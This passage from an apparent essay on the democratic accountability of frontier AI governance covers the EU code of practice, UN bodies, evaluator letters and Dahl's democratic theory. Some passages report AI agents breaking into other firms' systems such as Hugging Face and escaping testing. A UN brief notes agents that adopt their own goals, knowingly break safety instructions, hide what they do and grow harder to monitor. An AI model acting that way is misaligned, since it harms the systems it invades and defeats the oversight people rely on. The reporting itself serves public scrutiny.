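Groups outside the rich countries have even less money and access. In October 2026, 84 academics, civil society organizations and technical experts signed the letter "Centering Human Rights in AI Governance". Most are from the global majority, meaning the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere who make up most of the world's population. The letter came from MAP-AI, a project on participation in AI governance. A research center in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative lead the project jointly. The Initiative's members include Google, Meta and Microsoft as well as human rights groups.

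| Letter | Signatories | Addressed to | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | US government | Buy time to address risks and strengthen oversight |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter (September) | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society figures | Frontier AI companies | Admit independent evaluators on five minimum conditions |
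| "Trust Needs Evidence" (October) | 141 academics, civil society leaders, company staff and officials | Developers and others involved in evaluation | Shared standards and comparable evidence |
| "Centering Human Rights" (October) | 84, mostly from the global majority | All stakeholders | Inclusive oversight based on human rights |

Pielemeier, who directs the Global Network Initiative, found that all four support independent oversight but that few people signed more than one. He takes this as a sign of poor coordination, but it may also reflect differences in what the signatories want. An evaluator asking for a desk at Anthropic needs the company's consent, and so has a reason to write to it. Someone in Nairobi whose government lacks the staff to regulate AI gains little from that desk, so the MAP-AI letter gives more attention to inequality and weak regulators.

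The employees have the most leverage, because the labs cannot operate without them, and they chose to address an elected government. The MAP-AI signatories have the least, because they have no vote in the United States, do not work at the labs, and addressed their letter to everybody, so any one recipient can easily leave the answer to someone else.

### Rights and permissions

| Activity | Protection | Can the company take it away? |
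|---|---|---|
| An evaluator works inside a lab | Agreement with the company | Yes, by ending or not renewing it |
| An evaluator publishes evidence from inside | The same agreement | Yes, and it may already allow redactions |
| A safety employee in California warns a public authority of catastrophic danger | SB 53 and the courts | No |
| An employee tells a journalist about a dangerous but legal practice | Little beyond company policy | Mostly yes |
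| A nonprofit criticizes a lab | First Amendment and the courts | No, but legal demands can make it expensive |

An evaluator may be able to enforce its contract with a company while the contract lasts, but the public is not a party to it and would have to rely on the evaluator to act. A company can also close the accounts of outside researchers who test its models without an agreement, or threaten to sue them. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a 2024 workshop that supported legal "safe harbors" for this reason, to protect people who test AI systems in good faith.

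By Dahl's standard, outside criticism of the labs is an institution, as is a narrow kind of warning by employees in California. Alternative information from inside the labs still depends mostly on the labs' goodwill. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes to change this by making embedded evaluators one of five elements of federal legislation. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

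### A public register of decisions

Rosenbacke and colleagues want the public to know who made each important decision. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that his plan leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement. The supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and can eventually freeze a product, while evaluators at the labs can only inspect and report.

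Their first remedy is a record that a lab would write before acting on any consequential decision, including early ones such as which incidents to class as minor. It would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The lab would later add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary that named the person responsible, including any manager who overrode a warning, and showed whether anyone had objected, but not the objector's name.

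Such a register would have been useful in the summer of 2026. Somebody at OpenAI had decided in May, actively or by default, that the strange traffic did not require stopping the tests, and the public does not know who it was or whether anyone disagreed. Voters and legislators would also learn from the register about decisions that now never become public, such as starting to train a model before the company has finished reviewing the previous one.

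Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge some of the difficulties. People who fear blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, so the researchers would judge the process behind a decision rather than its outcome. Publishing names could also attract threats or help a spy choose whom to approach. Three of the researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

The largest difficulty is that the lab would keep the register itself at the start. Under the proposal, one lab could begin next week without waiting for a contract or a law, but the supervisor who is supposed to read the full record does not exist yet. The lab would therefore decide which decisions were consequential and write the summaries, and it could leave out an embarrassing decision without anyone outside noticing. A voluntary register would still create a dated document that a court or a legislative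 committee could later demand. To make the register a right, a legislature would have to define which decisions count, give someone outside the company access to the full record, and punish omissions. California could do so by amending SB 53.

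## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union (EU) already has binding rules on frontier models, while US senators could not bring such rules to a vote in 2026. The AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, approved the Act. They described the duties in broad terms and left the details to a code of practice. About a thousand people from companies, civil society, universities and governments started work on the code in September 2024, and it was finished in July 2025.

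### What a company gains by signing

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms linked to their models' capabilities. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold Thomas and Google propose for an American body.

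The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes it as a voluntary tool that adds no obligations to those in the Act. Signing changes how a company proves that it obeys the law. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models, mainly checks whether a signatory keeps to the code. A company that does not sign has to persuade the AI Office with its own evidence that, for example, its tests for bioweapons risk are good enough. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

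The Act also gave companies a reason to take the drafting seriously, because the Commission could have written common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready by August 2, 2025. The companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI are under no such pressure, since no federal rule would replace the project if they abandoned it.

### How a thousand people drafted it

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and governing them inside companies.

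| Step | Date | Public input |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation opens | July 30, 2024 | Almost 430 submissions |
| Opening plenary | September 30, 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people attend online |
| First draft | November 14, 2024 | 354 written submissions by November 28 |
| Second draft | December 19, 2024 | Comments due by January 15 |
| Third draft | March 11, 2025 | Comments due by March 30 |
| Final code | July 10, 2025 | Drafting closed |

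The figures come from the European Commission's own announcements, including its report on the opening plenary and *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). By the end, the Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. These totals measure participation, but not how much any comment influenced the code.

The timetable limited what comments could achieve. Participants had two weeks to answer the first draft, and the second appeared three weeks after that. The chairs conceded in their opening statement to the *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had concentrated on clarifications and essential details because time was short. The next round of comments ran over Christmas. A charity with one AI specialist would have found this pace much harder to keep up with than Google did.

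Speaking time was even more limited. Participants in working group meetings could answer online polls and send in written questions, but only ten preselected people could speak at each meeting, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. Four groups meeting three times each would have had about 120 speaking slots, enough for roughly one in eight of the original participants if nobody spoke twice.

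Model providers had these opportunities too, plus their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justifies the workshops on the grounds that the code is mainly addressed to providers. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The AI Office gave the other participants in the drafting high-level minutes. A civil society group could therefore learn that providers disliked a measure but not which company had objected, and it could not reply during the workshop.

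Elected legislators, not the AI Office, wrote part of this inequality into the Act. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers and national authorities to participate in drawing up a code, whereas civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process".

The third draft met so much criticism that drafting paused. MediaLaws reports that consultations with providers followed, and that the final version then appeared two months late. The chairs had also planned extra workshops for civil society and for firms that build products on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

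### Three provisions from the first draft to the last

The first draft listed six systemic risks for developers of the most advanced models to assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The third draft cut the compulsory list to four and moved discrimination to a second list of risks for developers to consider.

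A reasonable legal argument supports this. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and an old, small model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a new one. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions harm to fundamental rights. The final code kept the list of four but required developers to consider the other kinds of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, when identifying the risks their model poses.

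The first draft called for assessment by independent experts, and the third made this the general rule before a model's release. The final code keeps the rule with two main exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluators if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early enough and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal because few organizations can evaluate frontier models.

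The code's public transparency provisions became weaker during drafting. Under the first draft, developers would have published their safety frameworks and reports with sensitive passages removed. Under the final code, they publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office still receives the full documents.

Judging only by the direction of these changes, developers gained on publication, civil society groups recovered part of what they had lost on fundamental rights, and supporters of outside testing kept most of what they wanted. The changes are weak evidence of who had influence, because the chairs did not attribute each one to particular comments. The chairs may have changed a provision because a company had a good argument.

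### The charge of privileged access

Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, investigated the drafting while it was under way. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers, including Meta's comments on the second draft. It concludes that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and used them to weaken the code. The European Writers' Council, which took part in the drafting, also calls the procedure flawed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

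The charge about access is well supported, since the Commission's own pages describe the separate workshops. The claim that access weakened the code is harder to establish. The researchers could show that a company asked for a change and that a later draft contained it, but the chairs might have made the change anyway. Gilens and Page had similar difficulty separating the influence of average Americans from that of richer ones. The researchers also published their study on April 30, 2025, more than two months before the final text, so it does not cover the last revisions.

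Those last months drew further complaints. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* alleges that American providers met privately with the Commission and were the only participants to see the latest text. If this is accurate, their advantage went well beyond the workshops the Commission had announced. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that the US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

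In June 2025, the two campaign groups took a separate complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. They argued that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). They claimed that the Commission had earlier failed to respond to their concerns (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

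In March 2025, members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators on the AI Act, wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen of their "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the Act (ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025)). The partial return of fundamental rights to the code followed this letter. That sequence is the best available sign that elected representatives, who could not amend the code themselves, affected the text.

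In the opening statement to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs answered that they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Virkkunen later defended the finished code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders". Neither answer addresses whether some stakeholders had more influence than others.

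A better defense would be that a voluntary code is of little use if nobody signs it, so the chairs needed to know what companies could accept, and a workshop is a sensible way to find out. But the need for signatures also gave companies bargaining power that no charity had, since a charity cannot threaten to withhold its signature.

Companies had also dominated access to EU policymakers while the Act was being negotiated. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) found that 66 percent of that year's meetings on AI involving members of the Parliament, and 86 percent of those held by senior Commission officials, were with corporate interests. These figures do not measure persuasion, and a new law on an industry naturally produces many meetings with that industry, but only 14 percent of the senior officials' meetings were with anyone else.

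### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, in August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A later list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Several small firms from the first list no longer appear.

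Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it was too restrictive and set Europe "down the wrong path". TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest as "overreach", and that no Chinese company had signed. Whether or not they sign, all of these companies must obey the Act for any model they offer in the EU.

The signatories have formed a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. It held its fourth meeting on July 17, 2026, on safety, security and copyright (CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*). The working groups that included civil society ended when the code was published. Questions about what a vague clause requires in practice now go to the taskforce, which consists of the signatories and their regulator.

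### The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel

Elsewhere in the system, civil society has a permanent place in the Act's Advisory Forum. According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, it chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, academia and civil society. These members serve two-year terms, renewable once. Five EU agencies and standards organizations are permanent members.

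The Act requires the Forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. ECNL, a civil society group with a member on the Forum, counts only 36 members from registered non-profits, or 21 percent (ECNL (2026), *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*). Including academics makes the non-commercial share somewhat higher. In November 2026, the members elected one co-chair from each side: Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

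Under *Article 67* of the Act, the Forum writes opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which represents the member states. It must publish an annual report, but the Act does not oblige anyone to follow its advice. The Commission took nine months to select the members after applications closed. ECNL complains that the EU therefore lacked structured outside advice in the first half of 2026, when it was amending the Act.

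The Scientific Panel is smaller and more technical. On June 1, 2026, the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to advise on general-purpose models, systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Panel can, on its own initiative, send the AI Office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission still decides whether to act, so the Panel's role is closer to ordinary delegation than to guardianship.

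### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine model providers, and it promised not to fault signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*; 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

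The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Virkkunen did not name the companies that received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

By October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had broken into other firms' systems, but lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered these cases (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One likely difficulty is that most of the duties apply to models a company places on the EU market, and OpenAI was still testing the models that escaped.

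In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Three civil society groups, supported by two members of the Parliament, urged EU leaders to go beyond questions and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. In their letter, which Uuk summarizes, the groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

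Checking those declarations takes staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Even a regulator with strong powers can depend on developers to learn of incidents. 高 reports that Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

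### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament approved it in June (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), and the Council gave final approval on June 29 (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The law postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It did not postpone enforcement against providers of general-purpose models.

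*How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposals with technology companies' positions and finds them similar. As with the code, similarity does not show who persuaded whom. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the Act overregulates and the amendments mostly bought time instead of fixing it.

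The amendments also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, with effect from December 2, 2026. This ban was not in the Commission's original proposal and was added during the legislative process. So elected politicians could add an item that the executive had left out, at least once a bill was open to amendment.

### Accountable to voters, unequal among participants

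A complete chain of delegation connects voters to the code. Voters elect the Parliament, which elects the Commission's president, approves the other commissioners and can dismiss them all by a two-thirds vote. The Commission runs the AI Office, which picked the chairs. The Commission and the member states' AI Board then judged whether the finished code was adequate. The chain is long, and only about half of eligible Europeans voted in the 2024 election, but officials accountable to voters could have rejected the code.

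Control of the agenda is weaker. Only the Commission can formally propose changes to the Act, so a majority in the Parliament that wanted stricter rules would have to ask it for a bill. The AI Office decides when to update the code and whom to invite, though the Commission has promised a review at least every two years. Anyone can report a suspected breach through a public complaint tool, but the public has no similar way to make the AI Office reconsider the code. The code's drafters had no mandate to ask whether frontier development should slow down.

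The EU gives critics somewhat better legal protection than California does. Its whistleblower rules now cover reports of any breach of the AI Act, not only catastrophic dangers, and the AI Office has opened a confidential reporting channel. But most employees of the leading labs work in the United States, where European rules may not protect them from being fired. The Commission can also demand documents, which gives it information that developers do not control, although most of that information stays with officials.

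The code does worst on equal influence. The drafting process did not try to give comments from a developer and a parents' association equal weight. The arrangement is defensible as advice to an accountable executive only if the Commission corrects for this imbalance when it judges the code. The Commission approved the code within a month of publication, without publicly asking for changes.

It is also hard to show that the code changed with public preferences. The partial return of fundamental rights and the ban on sexual deepfakes suggest that pressure through the Parliament can work, but the publication duty was weakened and the rules for high-risk uses were postponed.

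The code may be temporary. The *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains that once European standards bodies produce a harmonized standard for these models and the AI Office accepts it, following that standard will give companies a formal presumption that they comply. This is a stronger legal benefit than the code offers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that the bodies writing Europe's AI standards lean heavily toward the technology industry and work behind closed doors. The public could therefore have less access to the drafting of the standard than it had to the drafting of the code.

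## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Voters in 27 countries have indirect influence over the EU's code of practice. Most people affected by frontier models cannot vote in the EU or the United States, and *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that 118 countries are outside existing international initiatives on AI governance. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, has tried to include these countries. On August 26, 2025, it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other groups, but neither can make rules.

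### Forty experts on three-year terms

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They write an annual report and briefs on topics they choose, and these must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel can therefore explain how a model might escape its developer's control, but it cannot tell anyone to delay the model. It synthesizes existing research and has no power to demand a company's records. Military AI is outside its mandate.

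The secretary-general invites applications and recommends 40 names, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The first Panel drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). In February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote and lost it 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Russia, China and many American allies voted in favor.

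The chain of delegation from voters to the Panel is weak. A citizen of a democracy elects a government that had one of 193 votes on the full list of names, and many of the other governments that voted had never won a free election.

Governments have little control over the Panel's members once they are in office. They have much more over the UN's climate panel, where they help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. Oweke, who represented developing countries in the negotiations, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted a loose link of this kind for AI, and that richer countries opposed it. The AI experts can publish findings that governments dislike, but no government can make them take up a question. That seems acceptable because nobody has to follow their advice, but it would be guardianship if the Panel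 could bind anyone.

The Panel's independence from companies is less secure. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. The General Assembly limited each employer to two members but set no limit for the industry as a whole. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest when nominated, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the Panel's report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. It names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. The critics stress that this is not evidence of capture. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

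### What the Panel found

The Panel released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, and its first comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the July findings. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence.

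On September 21, the Panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that let it. The Panel found that all three had come together in a real system. Its immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do (United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)). Stopping these agents therefore did not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

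Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treated a company's negligence as a technical puzzle. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and the ordinary remedy is to hold the company liable. This is partly unfair, since the Panel's brief traces the agents' behavior to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The critics are more persuasive when they ask why the Panel picked this incident first. Its members may choose their topics without explaining why, so a farmers' union worried about water for data centers has no formal way to request a brief, though the Panel does plan one on AI and the environment.

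### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue first met on July 6 and 7, 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, set the main topics after six months of consultation and over 1,500 written submissions.

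Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, data and skills. Most other groups put safety first. The people who write to a UN consultation are not a representative sample of any country's population, so this difference does not show that governments are ignoring their citizens. A minister whose country has no large data center may well be right that voters there want access to AI more than they want limits on it.

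The meeting produced a summary by the co-chairs. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's digital technology office, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise, provided people weigh it against the risks and build skills as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and institutions decide which countries benefit, so poorer ones need investment.
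- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of AI.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

This list would probably not require any government or company to change anything. It does not mention the pace of development or who should be able to stop a release. The General Assembly designed the Dialogue for discussion, so the co-chairs could hardly have produced a treaty, but they could have recorded sharper disagreements.

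Civil society groups found it easier to attend the Global Dialogue than to be heard there. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions complain that they had few chances to engage directly with governments and that too few women and Indigenous people were heard. They also ask the UN to help participants from poorer countries get visas. Many of these participants will need visas from the US government to attend the next Dialogue, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027.

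The leading AI companies had better ways to reach heads of government than the Dialogue. That same week in Geneva, a new commission of about 44 members included executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google alongside presidents and prime ministers. Several AI companies had also sent executives to a working lunch with G7 leaders in June. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Oweke said that technology companies had called for governments to act together on safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed AI. The United States sent a White House adviser to the Dialogue, not a minister.

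The 2027 meeting could produce slightly more. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold talks between governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities. Other groups can only contribute views. The 2027 Dialogue will be the last unless the General Assembly renews the mandate.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is trying a smaller forum. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a Manchester Compact calling for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). In September, he had argued that governments must make the biggest decisions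 about AI instead of leaving them to technology companies (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, 2026).

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover the home governments of nearly all frontier developers. But its declarations are not binding and it decides by consensus, so the American government could refuse at the G20 in Manchester what it refused at the UN in New York. Most countries also have no seat of their own in the G20.

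The plan makes British voters wait for an AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated law, despite pressure from Parliament. G20 leaders will not meet until November 27 and 28, 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Parliament could pass a law sooner without agreement from the United States or China. The usual excuse for waiting, that a national law cannot reach foreign labs, is weaker in Britain than in most places because Google DeepMind is based in London.

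### Dahl's case against international democracy

Dahl would not have expected much public control from any of these arrangements. In "Can International Organizations Be Democratic? A Skeptic's View" (1999), he answered no, arguing from four main premises.

Dahl began by arguing that a larger political unit can deal with larger problems, but each citizen has less say in it and must delegate more. A member of the US House of Representatives has roughly 780,000 constituents. In a world parliament of 700 members, each member would have nearly 12 million, and giving every constituent one minute would take 22 years without a break.

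This problem is worse for international decisions because they concern remote places and unfamiliar subjects, and officials often make them in private. Citizens can't judge these decisions from experience, as they can a school or a hospital, so they depend on the officials themselves to explain what is at stake.

Dahl's strongest premise is that citizens rarely control foreign policy, even in well-established democracies with parties, elections and a free press. They can be roused, as Americans were by the war in Vietnam, but leaders usually act first and persuade the public afterwards. If popular control is this weak in a country with all the institutions of polyarchy, it will be weaker still in an organization with almost none of them. The American vote against the Panel is a small example. Most Americans want restraint on AI, though not necessarily UN involvement, and very few can have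 known that their diplomats were voting on the Panel.

The last premise is that the world lacks a shared public. People accept losing a vote more readily when they feel they belong with the winners and expect their own turn. There are no worldwide parties or newspapers to create that feeling. There is also no obvious way to count votes. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 47,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion, so each of its citizens has about 30,000 times the voting weight of an Indian citizen. Votes in proportion to population would give India and China together more than a third of the total, which smaller countries would not accept.

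Dahl concluded that international organizations are "bureaucratic bargaining systems" run by political and administrative elites. He did not want to abolish them, since their benefits could outweigh the loss of democracy. But he wanted people to take that loss into account and not to grant them legitimacy they had not earned.

Dahl's premises are about degree, so they allow some international bodies to be more accountable than others. The directly elected European Parliament shows that voters can gain some control over decisions above the national level, although Europe took decades to build it among neighboring countries with much in common.

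### International rules that help democracy at home

Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik replied in "Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism" (2009) that Dahl's question was too narrow. They argued that an international body that is not itself democratic can still make its member states more democratic by restraining special interests, protecting individual and minority rights, and improving public debate. For example, a government that has promised in a trade agreement to keep tariffs low can more easily refuse to protect a well-connected industry at its customers' expense. They also accepted that some international bodies instead help special interests escape control at home.

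If the countries likely to host data centers adopted a common rule requiring testing, an AI lab would find it harder to avoid testing by building elsewhere. This would weaken the privileged position of business that Lindblom described. A legislature that accepted the rule would give up some freedom to set its own but gain the power to do what its voters want.

The UN has made no rules to restrain AI companies, and such rules would work only if governments enforced them. So far it can only improve debate. A health ministry with no AI specialists now has a free assessment by the Panel's 40 experts, and an opposition politician can quote it against the government. This is a gain in what Dahl calls alternative information, although the Panel relies heavily on evidence from developers.

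### Stakeholders instead of citizens

In *Global Stakeholder Democracy* (2008), Terry Macdonald questions the assumption that democracy must begin with the citizens of a territory. She argues that people are entitled to democratic control over public power wherever it lies, including in corporations and charities whose decisions seriously limit how others can live. Each such organization would answer to the people its decisions affect, whatever country they live in. Because nobody can hold an ordinary election among these people, she looks for other ways they could authorize representatives, monitor them and take away their power.

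A lab that decides whether to release a frontier model seems to be the sort of organization Macdonald has in mind. Her theory also explains why giving each government a seat is not enough, since a government may want access to AI so badly that it ignores citizens who fear the technology.

The difficulty is authorization, and inviting more groups would not solve it. More than 1,000 organizations went to Geneva, and some spoke for women, workers or Indigenous communities. Hardly any of the people they spoke for had chosen them or could dismiss them. A union with elected leaders can pass Macdonald's test, but an advocacy group that depends on two foundations probably cannot, however good its arguments are.

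### Who belongs to the demos?

If an American agency allows an AI model's release, only people under American law are legally subject to that decision, so Dahl's criterion of inclusion, read strictly, covers only them. But a model that helps criminals attack banks can hurt people in any country.

The obvious alternative is to include everyone a decision affects. Dahl considered this in *After the Revolution?* (1970) and found it attractive but awkward, because each decision would need a different electorate. The philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) pointed out a worse problem. Who is affected depends on what the decision turns out to be, so nobody can draw up a list of voters until the vote is over. Goodin's solution is to include everyone who might possibly be affected, which for many questions means nearly everyone in the world.

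Who should have a say over AI depends on the decision. How a chatbot should discuss Ghanaian politics mostly concerns Ghanaians, who could settle it through their own parliament. How many jobs a country is willing to automate is also largely its own affair. But releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe across borders puts people abroad at risk whether or not they ever use it. For this small class of decisions, a demos limited to the developer's country is very hard to defend.

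### An objector in Accra

A hypothetical bank clerk in Accra, Ghana, believes that a model an American lab is about to release will let thieves empty the mobile accounts her customers depend on. She wants the lab to wait six months.

She can vote in Ghana and lobby her member of parliament. Ghana could ban the model at home, but that would not stop a thief in another country from using it against a Ghanaian bank. Her government could raise the matter at the Dialogue in New York, perhaps months after the release, and she could submit a written comment. The Panel could study the danger but could not recommend a delay. Oweke points out that any member state can introduce a General Assembly resolution at any time, and Ghana's vote there equals America's, but the lab could ignore the result.

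| | Who takes part | Can it stop the release? | Can one government block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts | No | No |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members, companies and other groups | No | It makes no binding decisions |
| General Assembly | 193 states | No, it can only recommend | No |
| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | No, its declarations are not binding | Yes, in practice |
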